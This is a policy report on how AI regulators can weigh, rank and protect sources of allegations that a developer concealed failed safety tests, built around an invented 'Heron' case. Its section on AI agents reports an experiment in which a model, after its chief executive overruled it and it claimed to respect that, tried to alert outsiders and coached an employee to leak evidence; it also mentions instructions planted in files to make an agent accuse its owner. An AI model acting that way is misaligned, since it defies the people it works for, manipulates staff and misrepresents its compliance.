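Exact details help because they make a dishonest source easier to catch. An investigator can check a run date against the log, for example. But an insider with a grievance could surround one false claim with true details, so staff should check the fact the allegation depends on, not just the ones that are easy to confirm. Images need particular care, since anyone can now fake a convincing screenshot in minutes. Staff can ask where the original page is stored and who else can open it, without asking the source to copy more files.

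Genuine documents may still not answer the main question. Heron's screenshots are strong evidence that five runs took place but weak evidence of why Larkfield published two, because they would look the same if staff had thrown out three faulty runs. Overseers are likely to overrate an impressive document unless they ask which of the five elements it supports.

A source without direct access can still make a credible allegation. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains that the agency pays awards only for original information, which must come from the source's independent knowledge or analysis. Someone who has never worked for a developer can compare its system card with its framework and find a contradiction, as the Midas Project tried to do with GPT-5.3-Codex.

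Motive deserves less weight than it usually gets. A resentful former employee may choose which facts to report, but can't change what the test log contains. People who took part in misconduct often know the most about it, and the SEC still pays them for information. In fiscal 2025 it reduced four awards because the recipients had participated in the wrongdoing or profited from it, and eight more because the whistleblowers had waited unreasonably long to report. Delay can make evidence harder to obtain without making the information false.

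### The Heron allegation in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Staff first estimate how likely it is that a developer knowingly hid a failed test, given only an accusation without evidence. Suppose they choose 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. They then estimate how much more likely they would be to receive screenshots like these if the allegation were true than if it were false. If they settle on eight times, the odds become 8 to 19, or about 30%.

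The next day an engineer at Larkfield writes to the Attorney General and also reports that three of the five runs went over the limit. If the engineer read the run logs independently, staff might judge the message three times as likely if the allegation is true as if it is false. The odds would then rise to 24 to 19, a probability of about 56%. If the engineer is only repeating what the contractor said, the probability stays at about 30%.

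To decide whether to take a step, staff can compare its burden with the harm it would avoid if the allegation were true, measuring both in the same unit. The step is worth taking when the probability that the allegation is true exceeds the burden divided by the harm avoided. For example, if the harm avoided is 50, the probability must exceed the burden divided by 50.

| Step | Cost | Probability needed | Justified at 30%? | Justified at 56%? |
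|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary review | 1 | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Formal investigation | 10 | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Halt to the release | 25 | 50% | No | Yes |

Whether a halt is justified therefore depends on how the engineer learned of the scores. Staff can ask in one phone call. When they do, the engineer describes reading the logs directly, before hearing anything from the contractor.

Even so, 56% is a fragile basis for stopping a release. If the screenshots were only four times as likely if the allegation were true as if it were false, the probability would fall to 39% and the halt would no longer be justified. A sensible overseer would do the quick review first, because a day or two of checking could move the probability well away from the 50% threshold in either direction.

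The starting figure of 5% is also a guess, since regulators have little experience of allegations about hidden AI tests. Nuclear regulation offers a rough comparison. Over the five years to 2024, the NRC substantiated on average about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of those about companies that handle radioactive materials. An overseer shouldn't just replace 5% with 22%, because the NRC's rates already reflect the evidence submitted with each concern, and adjusting them again for the screenshots would count some of that evidence twice. The rates also cover many concerns that have nothing to do with concealment. Still, given these rates, an overseer who assumes insiders are nearly always wrong would probably dismiss many true reports.

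The calculation uses the same harm for all three steps, although a review prevents harm only if it changes what the overseer does next, and a year-long investigation can't prevent harm in the first month after release. It also treats the allegation as wholly true or wholly false, but Larkfield might have had a good reason to discard one of the high scores and none to discard the other two.

A more serious problem is that the 56% is the probability that Larkfield knowingly hid a failure, while the danger to the public depends on whether Heron can break into company networks. If someone at Larkfield copied the wrong scores by accident, the concealment claim is false, but the model is just as dangerous. When deciding whether to order a halt, staff should estimate the chance that Heron exceeds the limit, which could be well above 56%. The probability of concealment matters more when they are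 considering a penalty.

A very large estimate of harm can also justify a halt on almost no evidence. If someone values the harm at 5,000 instead of 50, a halt becomes worthwhile at a probability of 0.5%, so anyone able to describe a catastrophe could stop a release. Overseers can limit this by asking for evidence of the danger as well as of the concealment, such as which test the model failed and by how much. They should also account for the damage rivals could do by repeatedly exploiting such a rule.

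The 2% threshold applies only if reviewers have time to spare, and no office has the staff to review every allegation with a 2% chance of being true. When time is short, reviewing one allegation means giving up what reviewers could have found by working on something else. Suppose an office receives 100 equally serious allegations a month and can review 20. If the twentieth most credible has a 12% chance of being true, the threshold that month is 12%, the same as if each review were six times as burdensome. An overseer that keeps turning away allegations with well above a 2% chance of being true has a good argument for a bigger budget.

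### How nuclear and securities regulators sort allegations

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1999) said that its staff review every issue that counts as an allegation, and that an issue's significance for safety helps determine how quickly they do so. Reviewing every allegation is manageable because the NRC received only 261 in 2024, about one per working day. Allegations can arrive by phone, by email or in person, and staff may also find them in newspapers or on social media.

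An allegation review board decides what happens to each allegation. It consists of a senior manager, an allegation coordinator and at least one other member of the responsible office. An investigator and a lawyer should also attend if someone may have broken the rules deliberately. The board considers how significant each concern is for safety, assigns the work with estimated completion times, and records its reasons.

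| Time since receipt | What the NRC does |
|---|---|
| Within 5 days | The employee who received the allegation sends it to a coordinator |
| As soon as possible | The board meets, if there may be an "overriding safety issue" |
| Within 30 days | The board normally holds its first meeting on any other allegation |
| 6 months | The board meets again if the allegation is still open, and then about every 4 months |

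An overriding safety issue is an actual or potential threat to public health, safety or security that is immediate, significant or both. Managers can act on such a threat before the board meets. Staff generally wait until after the meeting to test any other allegation or discuss it with the company. An AI overseer would need a similar fast track, because a 30-day wait would end three weeks after Heron's release.

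If the board asks for an investigation, it assigns the case a high, normal or low priority. Investigators then begin with a 90-day evaluation phase, and they may close a case if the alleged conduct would break no rule even if it happened. AI overseers should check much earlier whether the alleged conduct would break a rule. Otherwise staff could spend weeks proving that a developer kept quiet about a failed test at a time when SB 53 did not yet require it to publish anything.

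In 2009 the watchdog group POGO objected to an NRC policy of sending "as many allegations as possible" back to the company concerned, and said the NRC should send as few as possible unless there was an immediate danger. The 2024 directive still tells staff to ask the company for information whenever that is possible and appropriate. Except in emergencies, it advises against asking if the request could expose the source or compromise an investigation, or if the allegation concerns the senior managers who would receive the request. At least one of these exceptions will usually apply to a claim that a developer concealed failed safety tests.

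The SEC has far more to sort. It received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2025, more than 100 per working day, although two people sent about 12,000 of them. The same two sent more than 14,000 the year before. Mondaq's *New Sheriff, New Stats* reports that tips, complaints and referrals together reached a record 53,753, up almost 19% in a year, and that the SEC closed 1,095 investigations.

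The SEC's annual report describes whistleblower award rules that encourage sources to do some of the filtering themselves before they submit a tip. If a tip leads to an enforcement action with penalties above $1 million, the whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected, which gives people who know the rules a reason to come early and bring original information. In fiscal 2025 the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people. The report does not explain how staff choose which tips to pursue.

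The SEC can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025. The rule covers only award claims, so it doesn't stop anyone from sending thousands of tips. An overseer could put a bulk sender's messages in a single file and check new ones for anything specific, so that they don't crowd out other people's tips.

AI overseers will probably receive a number of allegations closer to the NRC's, because few companies train frontier models. If so, they can give every allegation at least a brief look, as the NRC does.

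### The EU's three reporting routes

The AI Office has three separate channels, and two of them accept allegations about hidden tests of general-purpose models.

| Route | Who may use it | Anonymous? | Covers a developer's duty to test its model? | Response times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to the developer | Yes | Yes | Receipt within 7 working days; whether the office can handle the case within 14; feedback within 3 months, or exceptionally 6 |
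| Downstream-provider complaints | Businesses that build AI systems on the developer's model | No | Yes | None published |
| Complaints tool | Any person or organisation | No | No | None published |

The whistleblower tool is the natural choice for an insider. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who may use it. AIWI points out that people outside the EU can use it too, so the Heron contractor could report to the Commission as well as to California. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox that lets staff ask an anonymous whistleblower follow-up questions, which makes it much easier to turn a vague allegation into a specific one.

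The AI Office's deadlines suit ordinary cases but may be too slow for Heron, which is now eight days from release. The office could meet its first deadline by confirming receipt the day before release, and it might not decide whether it can handle the case until after customers have the model. The deadlines are maximums, and AIWI reports that three dedicated staff receive all the submissions, so someone could spot an urgent one sooner. A source who knows the release date should put it in the first line of the submission.

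The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) sets out a separate process for companies that build products on a developer's model to report alleged breaches of Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which include the duty to evaluate the most advanced models. The complainant must give its name, explain why it qualifies, and provide enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. A company that bought access to Heron and built a product on it could use this process if its own tests contradicted the system card. The trade publication PPC Land notes that the accused developer can obtain access to the file, so complaining would carry a commercial risk.

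The complaints tool is open to everyone but has a narrower scope. The European Commission excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, so a member of the public who suspects a developer hid a model evaluation can't use it to allege a breach of the evaluation duty. The tool covers AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, including products a developer builds on its own model. The division makes legal sense, but outsiders are unlikely to know whether their concern involves a model or a system. The AI Office tells people if their complaint falls outside its remit. It would help more if staff also passed misdirected allegations of serious danger to colleagues who handle models.

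### Anonymous sources, competitors and AI agents

An overseer that required a name and a document would reject some true allegations, especially from people who fear for their jobs. The NRC accepts anonymous concerns and counts them like any others. It encourages callers to leave contact details, but those who refuse can agree on a code phrase to identify themselves if they call again. With the numbers used for Heron, even an unsupported accusation has a 5% chance of being true, which is enough to justify a brief review if staff have time.

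Suppose someone anonymously reports, without documents, that Larkfield ran the cyberattack test five times and published two scores. Staff can compare that with the system card in minutes. They could then ask which version of Heron Larkfield tested each time, where it keeps the logs, and who decided what to publish. Good answers would make the allegation specific enough to pursue without revealing who sent it. If the writer gives only general accusations and does not reply, staff should search for similar messages about the same model, record this one in case a later allegation makes it useful, and move on.

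A competitor has a motive to accuse a rival and rarely has access to the rival's internal files, so its best evidence is usually a test that anyone can repeat. If a competitor reports that Heron breaks into 13 of 20 simulated networks, an overseer can ask a testing institute to run the same test without having to trust the competitor. But a successful repeat would show only that Heron is dangerous. To support a claim of concealment, the competitor would also need evidence that Larkfield had obtained a similar result and knew of it. Staff should ask how the competitor got any internal documents, since a former Larkfield employee who now works there may have seen the results directly.

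In Europe, a competitor with no professional link to the developer can use the complaints tool, according to *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvia's central bank. But it can't use the tool to allege a breach of the model-testing duties. To do that, it would have to qualify as a downstream provider by building a product on the developer's model.

AI agents, models that carry out tasks with access to files and email, are a newer source of allegations. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) describes an experiment that Anthropic published in July 2026. Researchers gave the model Claude Opus 4.5 the name Atlas and a job as an assistant in a simulated version of Anthropic's safety team. Among other instructions, they told it to "do the right thing, even when it's hard". They led it to find conflicting results in a safety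 evaluation of a forthcoming model. Atlas raised the problem with the team and then with a fictional version of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who replied that he had reviewed the evidence and decided to go ahead. Atlas told him it respected the decision, but then tried to alert outside researchers. When that failed, it passed the evidence to a junior employee and coached her on leaking it.

The scenario was artificial. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told the Bureau that researchers can set up such tests to produce a particular outcome, and that Anthropic seems to have an incentive to present AI as dangerous. The experiment shows that a model can send information about a safety test outside the company against its managers' wishes, but not how often a deployed agent would do this. Overseers should decide in advance how to treat an allegation that arrives this way.

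An agent may be able to read every log and compare every draft of a system card, but it may also be wrong about what it is looking at. The failed test that Atlas found was invented for the experiment. If Atlas had been able to email a real regulator, staff might have received a detailed, well-documented allegation about something that never happened. An outsider could also plant instructions in a file to make an agent accuse its owner. And a person could use agents to send thousands of plausible allegations, each worded differently, which would be harder to group than the tips from the SEC's two most prolific senders.

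Reports from an AI system and an employee may seem to corroborate each other when one is the source of the other. The experiment's lead researcher, Aengus Lynch, noted that much of the information that led the junior employee to leak had come from the AI. If the employee and the AI had both written to a regulator, staff might have mistaken them for two independent witnesses. In the Heron calculation, that mistake would raise the probability from 30% to 56% without any new evidence. Staff should therefore ask human sources whether an AI system found or summarised the evidence for them, and whether they have since opened the original files.

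Staff should treat an allegation from an AI agent as a lead. An agent doesn't meet the legal definition of a whistleblower, and the EU's anonymous reporting tool is for individuals with a professional connection to a developer. Staff should keep the message and any attached files, compare its details with the developer's published documents, and look for a person with direct access who can confirm it. Asking the developer whether the agent is genuine would be quicker but could alert it to the allegation.

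### A rule for ranking allegations

Staff should consider urgency as well as credibility when deciding which allegations to open first. A well-supported allegation about a model due for release in six months can wait a few weeks. A weaker one may be more urgent if the developer is about to publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, although that doesn't undo what people have already done with it.

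One workable way to rank allegations is to multiply three estimates: the probability that the allegation is true, the severity of the harm if it is, and the share of that harm that the overseer could no longer prevent if it reviewed the allegation in the ordinary order. Time to release and reversibility both affect that share. The table below again uses invented numbers and assumes that an allegation reviewed in the ordinary order waits 30 days.

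| Allegation of a hidden failure | Probability | Severity | Share lost by waiting | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron: on Larkfield's servers in 8 days | 56% | 50 | 30% | 8.4 |
| Similar model: weights public in 5 days | 15% | 50 | 100% | 7.5 |
| Heron, if the engineer had only repeated the contractor's account | 30% | 50 | 30% | 4.5 |
| Less dangerous chatbot: already on sale | 80% | 5 | 30% | 1.2 |
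| Similar model: on the developer's servers in 6 months | 56% | 50 | 0% | 0 |

The open-weight model scores almost as high as Heron, although the allegation about it is much weaker, and it would score higher if the engineer had been repeating hearsay. The allegation about the model due in six months scores zero for urgency, but staff shouldn't close it. It belongs at the head of the ordinary queue, with a review date well before the release. Staff can order that queue by probability multiplied by severity.

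Scores this rough need some safeguards. Before ranking anything, staff should set aside allegations that would involve neither a breach nor a danger even if true, and refer those that belong to another body. If an allegation involves severe harm, and the release or another irreversible step will happen before staff would normally reach it, someone senior should look at it the same day, whatever its score. Staff should recalculate scores when new evidence arrives or a release date moves, since developers often bring launches forward. Reviewing a few low-ranked allegations at random each month would also help the office learn which true ones its ranking misses.

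The Attorney General's staff rank Heron first. The probability of concealment is barely high enough to justify a halt, and they have eight days, so they start a preliminary review that afternoon.

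## Protecting the person who reports

A contractor and an engineer whom Larkfield employs directly have now told California's Attorney General about Heron's missing scores. They took similar risks, but California's whistleblower rules for AI developers protect only the engineer.

A source may need three kinds of protection. Secrecy keeps the developer from learning who made the report. If the developer punishes the source, a ban on retaliation lets them sue to get their job back or for money. An exemption from confidentiality agreements stops the developer from using a contract to forbid the report or sue over it. The first two are hard to combine because a source who sues can rarely keep their identity secret.

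### How often whistleblowers suffer for reporting

Public data on whistleblowers is scarce, partly because many stay anonymous. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports them. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, working mainly from interviews and news reports, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and what followed. They left a field blank when the evidence was unclear, so many results are ranges. For example, 17 to 20 of the 30 people (57% to 67%) suffered retaliation.

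| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Reporting harmed their career | 43–57% |
| Reporting helped their career | 17–30% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Had a moral motive, at least in part | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Made their first report outside the organisation | 50% |
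| Made their last report outside the organisation | At least 83% |

The choice of famous cases skews these figures. Anonymous sources seldom become famous, so 13% is probably too low for whistleblowers in general, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. The retaliation rate may be too high, because a dismissal makes a better news story than a quiet correction. The sample also leaves out people whose reports achieved nothing and people who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet. Even a representative sample of 30 would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Overseers can conclude that retaliation is common enough to plan for, but they shouldn't tell the Heron contractor that the risk is 60%.

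Many whistleblowers complain to their own organisation before they go to a regulator (see the last two rows of the table), so the developer may already know about the allegation and who made it. Staff should ask every source whom else they have told.

### Who can sue over retaliation

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports something they have reasonable cause to believe is illegal. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the legal research group LawAI, explains that the law now covers reports of SB 53 breaches. SB 53 itself adds protection for "covered employees", whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can also report a danger when no law has been broken, if they have reasonable cause to believe that it is specific and substantial and results from a catastrophic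 risk.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk is too high and too hard to prove. That is a problem for someone who sees an alarming result that the company has not yet misrepresented. It matters less when the company has concealed a failure, because a misleading system card may itself breach SB 53, and an employee can report it as illegal.

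An employee who sues must show that reporting probably contributed to the punishment. Under SB 53, as published by FindLaw, the developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A judge can temporarily block a dismissal if there is reasonable cause to believe the developer broke the rule, and the order stays in force during an appeal. The judge must also consider whether refusing the order would deter other employees from speaking up.

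The shift in the burden of proof matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. If her concerns qualified for protection under California law, the timing might be enough to make OpenAI prove its explanation. But her concerns about child safety would qualify only if she had reasonable cause to think the company was breaking the law.

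It is less clear how much money a wronged employee can recover. SB 53 provides for legal fees, but Luskin points out that it does not mention back pay or compensation and still allows agreements that send disputes to private arbitration. LawAI says that a successful employee could also get damages. That seems right, since the statute adds its remedies to those in other state laws, but an employee may have to argue this in court. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of the yearly revenue at which a developer counts as "large".

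Contractors have none of these rights. The Legislature removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower rules before passing the bill, according to the California Assembly. A contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period could argue in court that they are really an employee, but the Heron contractor can't count on winning. New York's general whistleblower law does cover contractors, as LawAI notes, and also protects reports of dangers far less serious than a catastrophe.

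California's rules don't cover outside evaluators either, who may be the first to notice that a developer has published only its good results. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) explains that these researchers often test a model under an unpaid partnership between their employer and the developer. The developer can't dismiss them, but it can end the partnership or press their employer to dismiss them. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone to whom a developer gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement. They cite early cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies. More than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases failed, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary. Congress extended the Act to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court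 confirmed in 2014 that it also covers employees of a listed company's contractors.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers far more people. It has applied to reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026, and it protects anyone who learned of a breach through work, including contractors and suppliers' staff, and relatives who might suffer for the report. Once a source shows that they reported a breach and then suffered harm, the employer must justify its actions. Compensation depends on each member state's law. AIWI notes that people outside the EU who use the AI Office's channel do not get the Directive's protection from retaliation, which depends on having a contract under EU law. The Heron contractor could therefore get confidentiality from the AI Office but no right to sue under the Directive.

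American employees have another option if a developer misled its investors. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, employees punished for reporting a suspected securities violation to the SEC can claim their jobs back, double back pay and legal fees. They must have reported to the SEC before the retaliation, so the engineer, who wrote only to California's Attorney General, does not yet qualify. AIWI says that reporting to the AI Office does not automatically forfeit this protection, so a source could write to both the SEC and the AI Office.

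### The federal bill

| | California law | EU Directive | SEC rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Employees | Anyone in a working relationship under EU law | Employees who reported to the SEC | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Staff of outside evaluators | No | Probably | Rarely | No |
| What the source must reasonably believe | That there is a breach of law or, for some staff, a catastrophic danger | That there is a breach of EU law | That there is a breach of securities law | That there is a breach of federal law, a security weakness or a substantial danger |
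| What they can recover | Court orders, legal fees and probably damages | Depends on the country | Job, double back pay, legal fees | Job, double back pay with interest, damages, legal fees |
| Reward | None | None | 10–30% of penalties above $1 million | None |

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would be the first federal law written to protect people who report AI companies. It would help the Heron contractor because the text published by the U.S. Congress bans retaliation against independent contractors as well as employees. According to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a source would complain to the Department of Labor and could take the case to a federal jury after 180 days. Gitau and colleagues give the time limit as six years from the retaliation, or three years from discovering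 the relevant facts if that is later, with a cap of ten years.

The bill protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" even when the danger breaks no law, a standard that federal employees have had for decades. But its definition also requires that the company failed to respond appropriately. Gitau and colleagues argue that this would let an employer defeat a claim by pointing to a token response. They also object that the bill covers breaches of federal law only. If the engineer alleged only a breach of SB 53, the bill would not help.

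Congress is unlikely to settle these points this year. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, Sayidali and colleagues report. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent in late September, and that it was still pending on 5 November. The House version has been in committee since May 2025 without a markup, when committee members amend a bill and vote on it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill will lapse with this Congress on 3 January unless it passes by then.

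### Agreements that forbid reporting

Much of the pressure for new laws came from OpenAI's contracts. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving the company, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it, risking nearly $2 million in vested equity. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali and colleagues. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

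Whistleblowers also complained to the SEC that year. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* summarises their letter, which alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required the company's approval before disclosures to federal authorities, and made workers give up any whistleblower award. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding a person from contacting the agency about a possible violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

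The law has also changed since then. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that stop covered employees from reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager who can deal with the problem. According to LawAI, the controversy also led to Grassley's bill. But Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, says the SEC now puts less emphasis on cases under the older rule, Rule 21F-17.

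Grassley's bill would double a whistleblower's back pay, but it does not expressly cover shares that a company takes back. An engineer who earns $300,000 a year and loses a year's salary would recover $600,000, less than a third of what Kokotajlo stood to lose. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to add a sentence that lists taking back equity as a form of retaliation, which would be an easy fix for an industry that pays its staff so heavily in shares.

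SB 53's ban on gagging contracts does not cover the Heron contractor, but the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives some help. Under that act, nobody is liable under trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of law. Larkfield therefore could not win a trade secrets case over the screenshots. It could still threaten to sue for breach of contract, although a court might refuse to enforce a confidentiality clause against someone who reports to law enforcement. The contractor would lose the federal immunity by posting the screenshots online, and SB 53 does not expressly protect public disclosure by anyone.

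### Whether to pay for information

A whistleblower usually suffers all the harm from a report that mostly benefits other people. This is the best argument for paying rewards, and it is particularly strong in AI, where salaries are high and the industry is so small that it is hard to find work elsewhere. Beri and Baker cite Wallmeier's 2023 review of experiments, which found that rewards make people more likely to report. Only 27% of their own sample had a financial motive, but this is weak evidence against rewards, since only four of the 30 used a process that could have paid them. They recommend paying whistleblowers the same share of the penalty as the SEC does, or a larger share if penalties are small.

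Critics worry that rewards attract false tips. Beri and Baker reply that false tips do little harm to compliance as long as they rarely succeed. That is true, but someone still has to read them. Another worry is that money could displace moral motives, and experiments on this have produced conflicting results.

A stronger objection is that these schemes reward people for penalties rather than for safety. If the engineer had persuaded Larkfield to correct Heron's system card before anyone relied on it, the public would have been better off, but there might have been no penalty to share. Debevoise similarly argues that a US Department of Justice scheme encourages employees to go to prosecutors before they tell their company, because it pays only for information the government does not already have. When a release is days away, an honest manager can stop it faster than a prosecutor can. The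 SEC partly addresses this by treating people who report internally as if they had reported to the agency on the same date, provided they go to the agency within 120 days.

The argument for rewards is good where managers may be part of the concealment, because telling them first gives them time to hide evidence. The argument also depends on the size of the fine. A 30% share of SB 53's maximum penalty would be $300,000 per violation, well below what a senior employee could lose. The EU's ceiling is higher, and even a 10% share of the largest fine for a company with €10 billion in turnover would be €30 million, but the AI Office doesn't pay rewards. A reward also arrives years after the report, if at all, so it doesn't help a source who needs a salary or a lawyer now.

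### How a developer can work out who reported

The AI Office makes the most detailed promises about confidentiality. AIWI says the Office needs a source's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. The Office has also committed to the Directive's confidentiality standard for national authorities, which covers a source's name and any other information from which someone could deduce it. The SEC accepts anonymous tips through a lawyer. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, but LawAI criticises it for setting no confidentiality rule for reports to the Attorney General. An older section of the Labor Code does require the Attorney General's office to keep hotline callers' names confidential, but only during its initial review.

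Withholding a name may not protect the person who reports when few people knew the facts. Suppose 60 people can open Larkfield's results page, and twelve of them did so after the fifth run. If the overseer's questions reveal that the source saw all five scores, Larkfield can narrow its search to those twelve. If they also reveal that the source worked on the cyberattack test, the list may shrink to three. Larkfield could then identify the source by checking which of the three took a screenshot that week, without breaking a promise or intercepting a message.

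AIWI, which has collected public reports of whistleblowing at AI companies without asking the companies for comment, says that OpenAI built a tool to find out which employees had access to leaked information. SB 53 does not expressly prohibit a developer from trying to identify a source. LawAI adds that an internal reporting channel can make a source easier to identify if only covered employees may use it, because fewer people could have made the report.

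Outside evaluators are even easier to identify. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes a visit in March 2026 in which one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. If an allegation had included details an outsider could have learned only on that visit, everyone involved would have known who made it.

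### Questions that would expose the contractor

The Attorney General's staff want to ask Larkfield about the missing runs. The obvious questions would come close to naming the contractor.

| Question | What it gives away | Safer question |
|---|---|---|
| Why does your results page show five runs? | The source can open that page | How many times did you run each test in Heron's system card? |
| Why did Heron break into 14 networks in the fifth run? | The source saw individual scores | What were the date, model version and score of every run of every test? |
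| What did contractors do on the cyberattack test? | The source's job and team | Who worked on each test, including staff, contractors and outside evaluators? |
| Who opened the results page last week? | Roughly when the source saw it, and the log itself names the contractor | None yet: leave access logs until the case needs them |

Staff can check whether someone who had read only public documents could have written the question. Heron's system card reports two runs without explaining why there were two, so any careful reader might ask how many there were in total. Staff can truthfully say they are reviewing the card before the release. They should not send Larkfield the screenshots, or copy an unusual phrase or rounding error from them.

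Widening the request increases the number of people who could have prompted it. If staff ask about all of Heron's tests and those of Larkfield's previous model, anyone who worked on either model becomes a possible source, and so does an outsider who read both system cards. Staff could also send the same questions to other developers with releases that month. But a wide request takes longer to answer, and only eight days remain. Staff can limit the delay by first asking for a single table of runs, then requesting documents only where the table raises doubts.

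Overseers should show the contractor their draft questions before sending them to the company, because the contractor may know which ones would reveal the source. If the contractor was the only person on shift for the fifth run, for instance, a question about that run could identify them. Every letter that questions a company should also include the same standard paragraph reminding it of the laws against retaliation, so that the reminder doesn't hint that a source exists.

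A board that receives the allegation has a harder task, because the people it would normally ask for help may be under suspicion. SB 53 requires large developers to share internal reports with officers and directors every quarter, but a report need not go to an officer or director accused in it. Debevoise advises investigators who know a source's name to keep it from everyone else, so in practice one director or an outside lawyer should hold it.

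### What the developer needs to know in order to answer

Larkfield has a right to answer the allegation, so in a formal case it needs to know that staff believe it ran the test five times, exceeded its own limit in three runs and published the other two. It does not need to know who told them, because if its own logs confirm the five scores, the case depends on those logs, and the company can explain or dispute them just as well without the contractor's name.

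This changes if the case depends on someone's word. Suppose the engineer says that a manager told staff to leave out the three high scores, and no email confirms it. The manager could fairly ask whether the engineer was in the room, misheard or had a grudge. If the engineer agrees to be named, the manager can test the account. If not, the overseer should look for another witness or a document, and should not impose a penalty based on a statement that the accused had no real chance to challenge.

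Overseers should therefore protect a source's identity most strictly at the start, when a mistake means only that the developer spends a few hours answering questions, and should reveal it only when a serious penalty depends on the source's evidence. The Directive similarly lets authorities reveal a source's identity where the law makes this necessary and proportionate in an investigation, including to protect the rights of the accused, but they must normally warn the source first. American courts can also order disclosure. Staff should explain this in their first conversation with a source, because someone who is told "we will never reveal your name" may take risks based on a promise the office can't keep.

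If the Heron case needs a named witness, staff should approach the engineer first. The engineer read the logs directly and, unlike the contractor, could sue under California law if Larkfield retaliated.

### Mistaken and knowingly false allegations

Suppose Larkfield proves that a stray password spoiled the three high-scoring runs and that its staff threw them out for that reason alone. The contractor made an honest mistake and should suffer no penalty. The office should tell the contractor why it closed the case and give Larkfield a written statement that it found no concealment. If customers or the press have heard about the allegation, the office should publish that statement. It should still keep the contractor's identity secret, since a company may be angrier once it has been cleared.

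LawAI points out that an employee needs only good faith to use SB 53's internal channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who believes a rumour and reports it without checking may therefore be allowed to use the channel but have no claim under SB 53 if the company finds out and punishes them. An overseer can't change that rule, but it can keep the person's name secret and explain what evidence would have helped.

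Sources who knowingly lie deserve no protection, and the Directive requires member states to penalise them. In the United States, lying to a federal agency such as the SEC can be a crime. If the contractor had edited the screenshots to turn an 8 into a 14, Larkfield would have a strong claim to compensation for a delayed release. But the overseer would have to prove that the contractor knew the figure was false, just as it must prove what Larkfield knew about the missing scores. Failure to substantiate the allegation would not prove that the contractor lied.

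If the person who reported is suspected of lying, staff who did not handle the original allegation should investigate. They should wait until the safety question is settled, unless there is a clear case of forgery. Without that delay, every accused developer would have a reason to first demand an investigation of its accuser. A forged screenshot would not prove that Heron had passed its test, so staff would still need to see the logs.

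## The preliminary review before a formal investigation

A preliminary review determines only whether an allegation justifies a formal investigation, not whether the developer broke the law. Reviewers work to a short deadline, examine only the conduct the source described, and make no finding against anyone.

A review can end in four ways.

| Outcome | When it fits | What the Heron review would have to find |
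|---|---|---|
| Close | Records contradict the allegation, or the conduct would break no rule | An appendix to the system card lists all five runs, and the contractor missed it |
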